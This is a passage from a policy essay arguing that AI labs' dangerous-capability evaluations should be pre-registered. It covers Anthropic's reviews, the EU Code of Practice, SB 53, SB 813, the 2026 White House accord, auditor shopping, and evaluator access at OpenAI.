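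Anthropic also promises to commission a roughly yearly review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. Pre-registration would suit this kind of review, because the reviewer could compare the deposited plan with the report without having to decide how dangerous the model was.

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a decision rule. For each risk, companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one that the model has not reached, or use another standard of acceptable risk if tiers are unsuitable. This settles in advance what the company should worry about, but the company can still choose the tasks, the elicitation and the cut-off score later.

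Under SB 53, large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could change a rule after seeing a result and still meet the deadline. But if a developer promised in its framework to register its test plans, it would be legally bound to do so until it changed the framework. A company that redacts these documents must keep the full versions for five years, which would help later investigators. According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework.

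Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

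The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who are supposed to check those controls. The companies could use that month to include registered test plans in the standards. Otherwise, an auditor might confirm that a company has a testing process but be unable to tell whether the company changed the rules after seeing the scores.

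Three major bills in Congress would set up evaluations of advanced AI under a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer. One of the bills would require approval before release. A regulator with that power could refuse to consider results from an unregistered test, much as medical journals can refuse an unregistered trial. Without such a rule, a developer seeking approval could still choose its most favourable analysis for the application.

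### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. If it can consult several auditors privately before choosing one, it gains another kind of analytic flexibility. Suppose that each of five auditors has a 30% chance of approving a doubtful report, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them will approve it is

*1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83*

The remedy is to name the auditor in the registered plan, before anyone has results to show.

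Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but since April 2026 the trust that helps oversee the company has had to approve them. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people conducting the review may not have close personal ties to anyone there. Reviewers should also not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue and reputation, which still allows an organisation that gets most of its income from them. A review that the developer pays for can still have value, and METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. But an auditor that expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, just as a developer has a reason to hope its evaluations rule out a dangerous capability.

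Other people in the debate have interests too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's provisions on independent assessment contain a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may carry out an audit, though this doesn't make her wrong. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator who expects to find danger can interpret an ambiguous score to fit that expectation, just as a developer can, and a registered plan would restrict both.

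California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification could exclude unqualified auditors, but a company could still choose the most lenient of the qualified ones. A stronger arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and pay them from it. That body would need enough expertise to assign auditors well, and it might face political pressure.

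An auditor needs enough access to find out what happened before the official test, whoever pays. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Full access would matter for pre-registration because an evaluator who could search the company's logs might find trial runs that a hash cannot reveal.
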